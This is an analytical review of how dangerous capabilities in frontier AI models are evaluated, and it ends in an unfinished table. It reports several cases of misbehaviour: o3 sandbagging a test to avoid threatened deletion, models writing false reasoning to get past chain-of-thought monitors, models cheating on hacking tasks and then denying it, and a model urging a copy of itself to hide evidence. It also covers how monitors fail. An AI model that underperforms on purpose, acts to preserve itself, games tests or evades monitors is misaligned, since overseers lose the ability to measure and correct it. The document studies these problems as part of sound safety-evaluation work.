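Evaluators can try to show that they got at least as much out of a model as the people they worry about could, without having to find the most that anyone ever could. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors testing a model. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists, so their failure is good evidence that the terrorists would fail too. The same team couldn't match everyone who works on open models, so its failure is weaker evidence of what that larger group could do.

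This argument requires evaluators to specify the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to extrapolate its elicitation effort to the resources available to the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this point and noted that it didn't specify those resources.

A second line of evidence is a score that stops rising as the budget grows. If ten times the budget adds nothing, the budget is probably not what limits the model. AISI wants to use such plateaus to define a minimum informative budget for each test. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau applies only to the set-up tested, and that other tools or several parallel attempts might still raise the score. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores don't establish an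 upper bound on what the models can do.

Evaluators also need to find out where the model failed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" exercise, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking control systems. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version of the model later completed both of AISI's simulated networks. The newer version may have been more capable, but a developer who had treated the original failure as an upper bound on the model's ability would have had to withdraw that claim.

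METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons this estimate might be far too low. Giving the model more than 5 million tokens made only a modest difference, and the model did worse with OpenAI's own scaffold than with METR's. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR had found those tasks by reading only failed runs, which could only push the estimate up. None of these changes was large enough to alter METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research or of surviving on its own outside human control. That conclusion also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify.

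### Safety margins

People will keep using a model for months after its evaluation, with tools that did not exist when it was tested. The developer may also train stronger versions before the next round of tests. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a "safety buffer", with safeguards starting before a model reaches the level of ability considered hazardous.

METR's margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered six months of further development. It had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. If a horizon starts at *T* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *T* × 2^(6/*d*) after six months. This simplified version of the calculation gives:

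| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (best estimate) | 4.9 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 5 h 50 min (top of the interval) | 10.6 hours | 16.5 hours |

METR combined the uncertainty in the starting point with the uncertainty in the growth rate, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model in-house before the release. Its worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, below 20 hours, which METR still considered too low for catastrophic risk of the kinds it was studying.

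The growth part of this margin is well justified, because it comes from years of measurements and anyone can check the arithmetic. The 20-hour threshold is closer to a judgement. METR reasoned that speeding up AI research tenfold would require automating almost all engineering, since just reviewing a model's code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, but no measurement links a particular time horizon to a particular acceleration of research. The margin also depends on the pace of growth. With a doubling time of three months, the top of the interval would have reached 23 hours, and METR stated that it could not rule out a break in the trend. In cyber tasks, AISI has since seen Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do significantly better than its trend predicted, and it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

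Some developers apply a safety margin without stating its size. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records a precautionary decision in biology and chemistry, but readers can't tell from it how far below the High threshold a model would have to score to avoid the safeguards.

How long a safety margin has to last depends on who holds the model's weights. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, evaluators can repeat the tests as elicitation improves, and the developer can add safeguards if the results change. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, the margin has to cover every later improvement that anyone makes.

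### When tests overstate the danger

A high score can also mislead, because models may have memorized leaked test questions or may exploit loopholes in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples of models that searched for answers online, disabled the checks that a program must pass, or found solution files left in the test environment. Counting such cheating as success would have raised METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

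Elicitation can itself inflate a score. If evaluators try 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%, the best of the 20 will score about 42% by luck alone. The network therefore advises evaluators to choose their prompts on one set of tasks, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and to report results only from the rest. METR deliberately produced an extreme example by scoring an imaginary agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, far longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

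Proxy tasks tend to be tidier than real tasks, with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. METR found that agents which solved many hour-long programming problems could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Its study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found little or no productivity gain from AI, even on short tasks. Cyber tests often lack a competent defender. When Mythos Preview succeeded on one simulated network, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

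METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability because agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. This is reasonable if tidy benchmark tasks raise scores more than incomplete elicitation lowers them, but evaluators have measured the two effects on different tasks and mostly on different models. Which effect is larger probably varies by field. In hacking, where a larger token budget can multiply the time horizon several times over, the effect of incomplete elicitation may well be larger.

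## What if the model's own behaviour distorts the test?

A model's own behaviour can distort a test result, just as poor prompts and small budgets can hide an ability the model would readily show. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, looks less capable than it is, which leads to false negatives. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is if evaluators count the result as a success. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can distort a result in either direction.

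### Sandbagging

In a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note threatening high-scoring models with deletion. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has warned that a person could also instruct a model to sandbag, or deliberately lower its score, on a dangerous-capability test.

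Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge the model unlikely to be underperforming strategically. This check works only if the model's written reasoning is honest. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models wrote false reasoning and got past a chain-of-thought monitor 16% to 36% of the time.

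### How often do evaluators get it wrong?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams that AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety group FAR.AI set up to measure evaluators' error rate on models of known ability. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test. The other three were benign, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead an investigator.

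A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made any of the models. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying *probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model:

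| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its first report named Cedar, which was sandbagging, as the only model fit for release. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average, and calling every model benign would have got three. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, but that doesn't explain the wrong verdicts.

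The blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It wrongly accused all three benign models at first and two of them at the end. These numbers are too small to give a general error rate, because missing one of two sandbaggers is compatible with a long-run miss rate from about 1% to 99%. In an easier trial game, the team again caught one of two sandbaggers but accused no benign models, so the result depends heavily on how hard the red team tries.

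The researchers examined ten detection methods, some of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers. Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because its mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. Changing the prompt raised some benign models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. Yew was a copy of the small model that the blue team had as a trusted comparison, with extra layers added. The layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected more from it and took its weak results as a sign of sandbagging.

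Probes did better, giving raised readings on Cedar across many tests, but the team did not trust the readings enough to act on them. Double negatives also set off the probes in Baobab, and the probes on Oak did not work at all. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

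Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to catch than it was in the game. Taylor and colleagues comment that a model which decides for itself when to underperform would probably have to reason about it, and a monitor might read that reasoning. But such a model might resist attempts to bring out its ability, which the models in the game did not.

### Why training recovers ability but cannot identify sandbaggers

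In the second phase, the blue team trained every model except Yew, each time on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on hacking tasks, but a later check found that one example would have raised its score there by about 35 points, probably enough to expose it.

Training of this kind makes a correct style of answer more likely, whatever had been preventing it. A sandbagging model stops underperforming, but an honest model that had been using a poor format or a careless approach also improves. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to believe it was sandbagging. The trusted comparison model also gained 10 points, on a set of reasoning tasks. Oak had been hiding only 13 points of ability on the hacking tasks, so most of its 35-point gain came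 from something else. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training produced the highest score, which would favour lucky results in every model.

Some of the gains did not reflect general ability. After training, most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always responded the same way, and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often don't need to know why a model scored low. If training brings out the ability, they have a better estimate of what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test tasks before evaluating them. Finding out whether a model was sandbagging still matters, because a model that deceives evaluators on one test may be deceptive elsewhere.

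The recommendation has practical limits. Someone must supply a correct demonstration, which is difficult for open-ended work such as planning research. Training on other tasks did not reveal Oak's sandbagging, because Oak sandbagged on only one kind of task. Outside testers also do not always get the access they need to train a model, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes.

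### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test of its dangerous abilities may underperform or try harder, and its response seems to depend partly on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B. When the model reasoned that a request was a test of its abilities, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the request was a test of its limits. Writing one of these framings into the start of the model's reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. An evaluator who reports only how much test awareness fell therefore hasn't shown which way the result moved.

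The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to search a model's output for remarks about being in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because models are probably sometimes aware without writing it down. AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the model's system card in February 2026, show how misleading the counts can be:

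| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newest model was the best at telling tests from real use when asked, but counting only its remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen sharply. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not have been thinking about it during the test, so the true rate of awareness could lie anywhere between the rate of remarks and the rate of correct answers.

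Developers can also look in a model's activations for signs that it knows it is being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used AI investigators with tools for doing this and reported that awareness of a test was linked to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of that awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers need such an estimate to correct the results.

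Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time. In its statement in the system card, Apollo said the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

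AISI tested the same model for three working days and reported no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested complicated the result. AISI saw few remarks about testing and Apollo saw many, probably because they used different scenarios. Both groups studied how the model tends to behave, so their results provide little evidence about its ability in biology or hacking.

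Such refusals seem to be rare. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists 16 entries, and Opus 4.6 is the only one for which Apollo declined a formal assessment. In May 2026 Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, but still published findings. The list gives no rate above which Apollo would decline. Withholding a conclusion prevents a developer from presenting a weak test as a clean result, but the developer can still release the model without that evidence.

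### Apollo's case for white-box access

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. If models recognise tests without saying so in their output, evaluators cannot tell from that output whether good behaviour is genuine. Apollo therefore asks for access to chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and activations. It also asks for *steering*, which changes a model's activations as it runs, here to suppress its recognition of a test. If a developer's own evaluators use such a tool, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent.

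The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3. When researchers removed remarks about testing from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This supports letting evaluators edit a model's reasoning text, but the researchers did not read the model's activations.

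Some of the evidence for tools that examine a model's internals comes from Anthropic. It found signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't say so in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned this awareness in 0.8%. Suppressing the internal signs of awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. Researchers have also tested probes on open models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), rewording the prompts reduced the accuracy of a model's own answers about its situation to below chance, but a probe on its activations still scored at least 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

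Other experiments are less favourable. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether awareness was hiding a tendency towards self-preservation. Suppressing awareness did not raise the measured tendency in either of the two models that the researchers could steer. In one of them, steering in either direction lowered the rate, from 33.2% to 22.4% in one direction and to 27.0% in the other, which suggests that steering may disturb a model in ways unrelated to awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that a sentence in the system prompt changed a specially trained model's behaviour more effectively than steering did. An evaluator with black-box access may be able to add such a sentence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) raises the problem that probes can also react to the format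 of a prompt instead of to awareness.

Fine-tuning and the ability to edit a model's reasoning are better supported than reading or steering its activations. Apollo would benefit from wider access, and its claim that awareness always matters goes further than these experiments support. Its request for equal tools is still reasonable, even if the tools are imperfect, because when a developer uses steering to argue that a model is safe, outsiders cannot check that argument without steering the model themselves.

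### Cheating

AISI counts a model as cheating when it breaks a task's stated rules or takes a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. In July 2026 it published results from five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, with 475 runs per model. All five cheated, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched for solutions online and others attacked systems outside the exercise. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

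More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, so AISI attributes much of the difference in cheating rates to how developers train their models. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for cheating by applying the same discount to every model's score.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When AISI asked, models described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought often contained no reasoning about the forbidden step, and some models reasoned about whether an action was cheating and took it anyway. AISI now combines human review with an AI monitor, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports.

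### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026 cheating left METR without a usable measurement. OpenAI had given it access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR produced three estimates:

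| How METR treated detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the year before, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate by about 40%. Here it multiplied it by more than 23.

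No scoring rule solves the problem of cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task 100 times, succeeds honestly in 30 runs, fails in 50 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success and 37.5% if evaluators leave those runs out. The rate without cheating could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, because nobody knows how the 20 runs would have ended. Leaving them out gives the right answer only if the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat when they are stuck.

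METR considered none of its three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks that mattered most to the result, and the interval stretched to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate was far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also believes the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

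It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI ability. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

The benchmark scores are better evidence than they may seem, because if the model had cheated on those tests too, its scores would be too high, and a conclusion that it was not too capable would err on the side of caution. Poor elicitation or sandbagging would make the scores too low. The trend is weaker evidence, because a forecast that assumes steady progress can't reveal a sudden jump. The comparison with existing models helps only if those models are well below the threshold.

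METR had cleared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly because its worst-case estimate stayed under 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met that standard, since even the lowest of its three estimates has an interval reaching 40 hours. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol may well be right, but it relies on judgement instead of the kind of measured margin that supported the earlier one.

Later results give it some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update that METR published in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system that cannot design useful evaluations is unlikely to automate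 AI research completely.

### Is visible misbehaviour reassuring?

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and OpenAI told METR about incidents it had found itself. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, because it suggests monitoring would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use extensively and with not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

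Evaluators know only about the misbehaviour they catch. Suppose that one monitoring system detects 90% of clumsy misbehaviour and 80% of careful misbehaviour, while another detects 90% and 10%. Both would produce the same long list of clumsy incidents, so evaluators cannot tell from that list which system a company has. Redwood Research similarly argues that a clean alignment assessment is evidence only if the assessment reliably detects misalignment. To measure that, someone has to plant careful misbehaviour and see how much of it the monitors find, as the auditing game did for sandbagging.

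METR acknowledges part of this problem. The incidents included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence, and METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The concern is reasonable, but it means that neither more misbehaviour nor less can confirm that monitoring works. METR adds that checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

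OpenAI's openness still has some value, since a company that hid such incidents would give outsiders less information. But in July, weeks after METR's evaluation, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to obtain a benchmark solution. Monitoring did not stop them in time. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

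## How do evaluators reach a defensible conclusion from evidence they cannot fully check?

Evaluators can rarely check everything their conclusion depends on, but they can state what they tested and what they took on trust. A defensible conclusion consists of a claim with stated limits, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and an account of what would overturn it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks assessors to identify which assumptions rule out other interpretations of a result. It warns that completing a documentation checklist cannot establish the connection between the evidence and the claim.

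"The model is safe" is an overconfident finding because it leaves all of this out. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI summarises in the model's system card, provides the material for a better version:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-5 is unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. This would probably stay true after a further improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. The claim does not cover misuse by people. |
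| Evidence | The model's 50% time horizon on software tasks was about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), in line with the long-term trend. An AI monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. |
| Assumptions | The tasks measure skills that AI research needs. METR's set-up brought out most of the model's ability. Training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. |
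| What would overturn it | A tool that multiplies the time horizon, proof that the model underperformed on purpose, or research that speeds up far more than the scores predict. |

The claim and the measurements are METR's, and the last row is an illustration. A critic can now dispute a single assumption and ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, better elicitation would have had to raise the best estimate of the time horizon more than sevenfold to reach METR's 20-hour limit.

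A narrow claim is easier to defend, but it may leave out a risk that matters. METR assessed whether GPT-5 could sabotage work at its developer, OpenAI. It left most of that question out of its later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because a convincing answer might require much closer collaboration with the company.

### Stating and justifying the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one, and let outside experts review the justifications. Concluding that a model is safe because it failed a test assumes that evaluators considered every serious route to harm, that any model able to do the dangerous task would pass the proxy task, and that elicitation was adequate.

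Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Experts can study what malicious people know, and evaluators can give themselves advantages that such people lack, such as helpful-only models and fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own. The model might find a route no human thought of, or complete the dangerous task without the skill the proxy measures. Evaluators would also have to get close to the limit of the model's ability, because they have no human attacker to compare it with.

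Predicting the abilities of future models requires further assumptions. Developers look for *precursor* abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, basic programming comes before writing code with a hidden backdoor. A precursor gives warning only if the dangerous ability depends on it and enough training separates the two for evaluators to notice the precursor and stop training. Barnett and Thiergart say that no method can predict the size of that gap. They also pointed out in 2024 that nobody had a track record of such forecasts. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put its own track record at about eight months.

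One proposal is for regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Taken literally, this rule would stop work on the most capable models because, according to its proponents, nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* is more permissive. Under its standard, people can be justified in acting without ruling out every other explanation, and the evidence they need depends on how severe and reversible an error would be.

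The disagreement matters less while a model is far below a threshold, because a moderately wrong assumption about elicitation would not change the verdict. As models get closer to the threshold, the same error can reverse the verdict, which makes Barnett and Thiergart's demand harder to dismiss.

### The inability argument and what could defeat it

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. The simplest kind for AI is the *inability argument*, an argument that a model could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards.

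*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could make this argument about hacking. The developer starts with the claim that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides it into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each scenario, runs the model on them in several set-ups and compares the results with what the apprentice can do. The developer concentrates on testing the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

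Every step from evidence to conclusion depends on an assumption. Goemans and colleagues use the term *defeater* for a reason the evidence may not support a claim.

| Step | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| From cyber risk to scenarios | The list contains every serious scenario | The model enables a new kind of attack |
| From scenarios to proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks would fail in a real attack | A real attack can succeed without the tested skill |
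| From proxy tasks to results | The set-up brought out the model's ability | A larger budget or better tools raise the score |
| From results to release | Conditions stay as they were | New tools appear after release |

Goemans and colleagues don't think testing can rule out new kinds of attack, so the developer has to monitor use of the model after release, and respond and revise the safety case when something unexpected appears.

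Pattern Labs, a security organisation, tested GPT-5 on cyber challenges, allowing it 50 turns on each. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. This conclusion has two possible defeaters, or reasons it might be wrong. The first is the small number of hard challenges. If the four were a random sample, the model's true success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 53% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The second is the turn limit, which may have kept the model from solving more challenges.

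Running more attempts has already shown that one system could do a task it had seemed unable to do. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed all 16 attempts at a simulated break-in, according to its system card. When OpenAI later ran 30 attempts, the system succeeded once. A system with a success rate of one in 30 would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time. Results on the simulated networks also cast doubt on testing only the easiest scenarios. GPT-5's smaller version did better on these networks than the full model, so a model's strengths don't always follow the order people expect.

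Some inability arguments rely on the wrong evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives sample wording for the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it with training that makes the system refuse harmful requests. Refusal training can't support so broad a claim, because someone with the weights can train the refusals away.

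Developers may also overlook objections, or defeaters, to their own safety case, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends bringing in outsiders to look for them. It also reports that credible numerical estimates of confidence are very difficult to obtain. Goemans and colleagues likewise avoid a numerical risk threshold, because it would suggest more rigour than current methods have. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which advocates the method, sketches an inability argument but says that it may not be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

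### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

METR could not check how OpenAI had trained GPT-5 or what the company's researchers had seen, so it listed the facts its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI to confirm them. The first two columns of the table below condense OpenAI's published summary of its answers and the assumptions they supported. The third column follows from the first two.

| What OpenAI attested | What METR could infer | If the attestation were false |
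|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The scores and the chain of thought are not misleading | The model may be more capable than it looked, and clean reasoning would say little about sandbagging |
| The measured abilities fit the growth in training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | Experience with earlier models would be a poor guide |
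| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | METR's results match what OpenAI's own researchers know | The time horizon could be far too low, and the safety margin with it |

Because of this information, METR considered its conclusions much better supported than those of its earlier pre-release evaluations. The wording still leaves gaps, since a technique that improves performance moderately is not "drastic", and a company can truthfully know of no contrary evidence if it has not looked for any. Readers can't examine the exact wording because METR removed it from the public report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

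An honest attestation can also be wrong. During METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic stated in its checklist answers that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of the report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing and found no substantial inconsistencies.

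OpenAI later found a similar error in its own training. During reinforcement learning, the AI graders had sometimes been able to read the chains of thought of the newer models they were grading, although company policy forbade this. OpenAI noticed only after it built an automated system to search for the problem. The affected models it listed included GPT-5.4 Thinking but not the GPT-5 version that METR had tested. Before that search, an employee could have sincerely attested that no such training had happened.

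OpenAI's follow-up experiments found no clear damage. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that these experiments removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Redwood also considered three ways to treat facts that a company keeps private. OpenAI's analysis looks very reasonable if readers assume the best about those facts, somewhat weaker if they ignore claims for which OpenAI showed no evidence, and not convincing at all if they assume that OpenAI reported selectively to reassure them. Evaluators who rely on attestations can report which approach they took, since the same evidence may support a conclusion under one approach but not another.

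A false attestation does the most damage when a conclusion depends heavily on it. Anthropic, too, accidentally trained some models against their chains of thought, but Redwood Research noted that the company's risk report did not rely much on monitoring that reasoning. A false attestation about such training could have done more damage to METR's conclusions about GPT-5, because METR had used the model's reasoning to look for sandbagging.

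METR asked for more in later evaluations. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI also attested that it did not depend on the model for critical safety work and did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. By the time it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) was using a broader risk questionnaire.

### Combining lines of evidence

Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of three tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

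Now suppose the tests share an assumption, for instance that the model isn't holding back, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every test misses. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 30%, the rate when the assumption holds has to be about 22%. The chance that all *n* tests miss is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22^*n*:

| Number of tests | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared assumption |
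|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

When the tests share this assumption, the chance that they all miss never falls below 10%, however many tests the evaluators add. Once evaluators have two or three tests, they gain more by checking the assumption than by adding more tests.

In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR relied on the time horizon, the model's reasoning and OpenAI's attestations. These lines of evidence aren't independent. Sandbagging would have made the time horizon misleading, and METR looked for sandbagging mainly in the reasoning, which was informative only if OpenAI's attestation about training was correct. This dependence remains even though METR was confident that GPT-5 genuinely failed at least seven tasks it never solved, because a capable model might fake a convincing failure. METR thought that doing so consistently without detection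 was well beyond current models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR has also reviewed complete arguments written by a developer. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports argue that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. For the October 2025 review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. In March 2026, it again saw an unredacted report and an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

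For each major claim, METR graded the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information separately, and recorded whether it agreed. An issue was "significant" if it created meaningful doubt about a claim, and "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. The table compares some of METR's verdicts on the two reports. Anthropic worded its claims differently in each report, so the claims match only approximately.

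| Anthropic's claim | October 2025, Claude Opus 4 | March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
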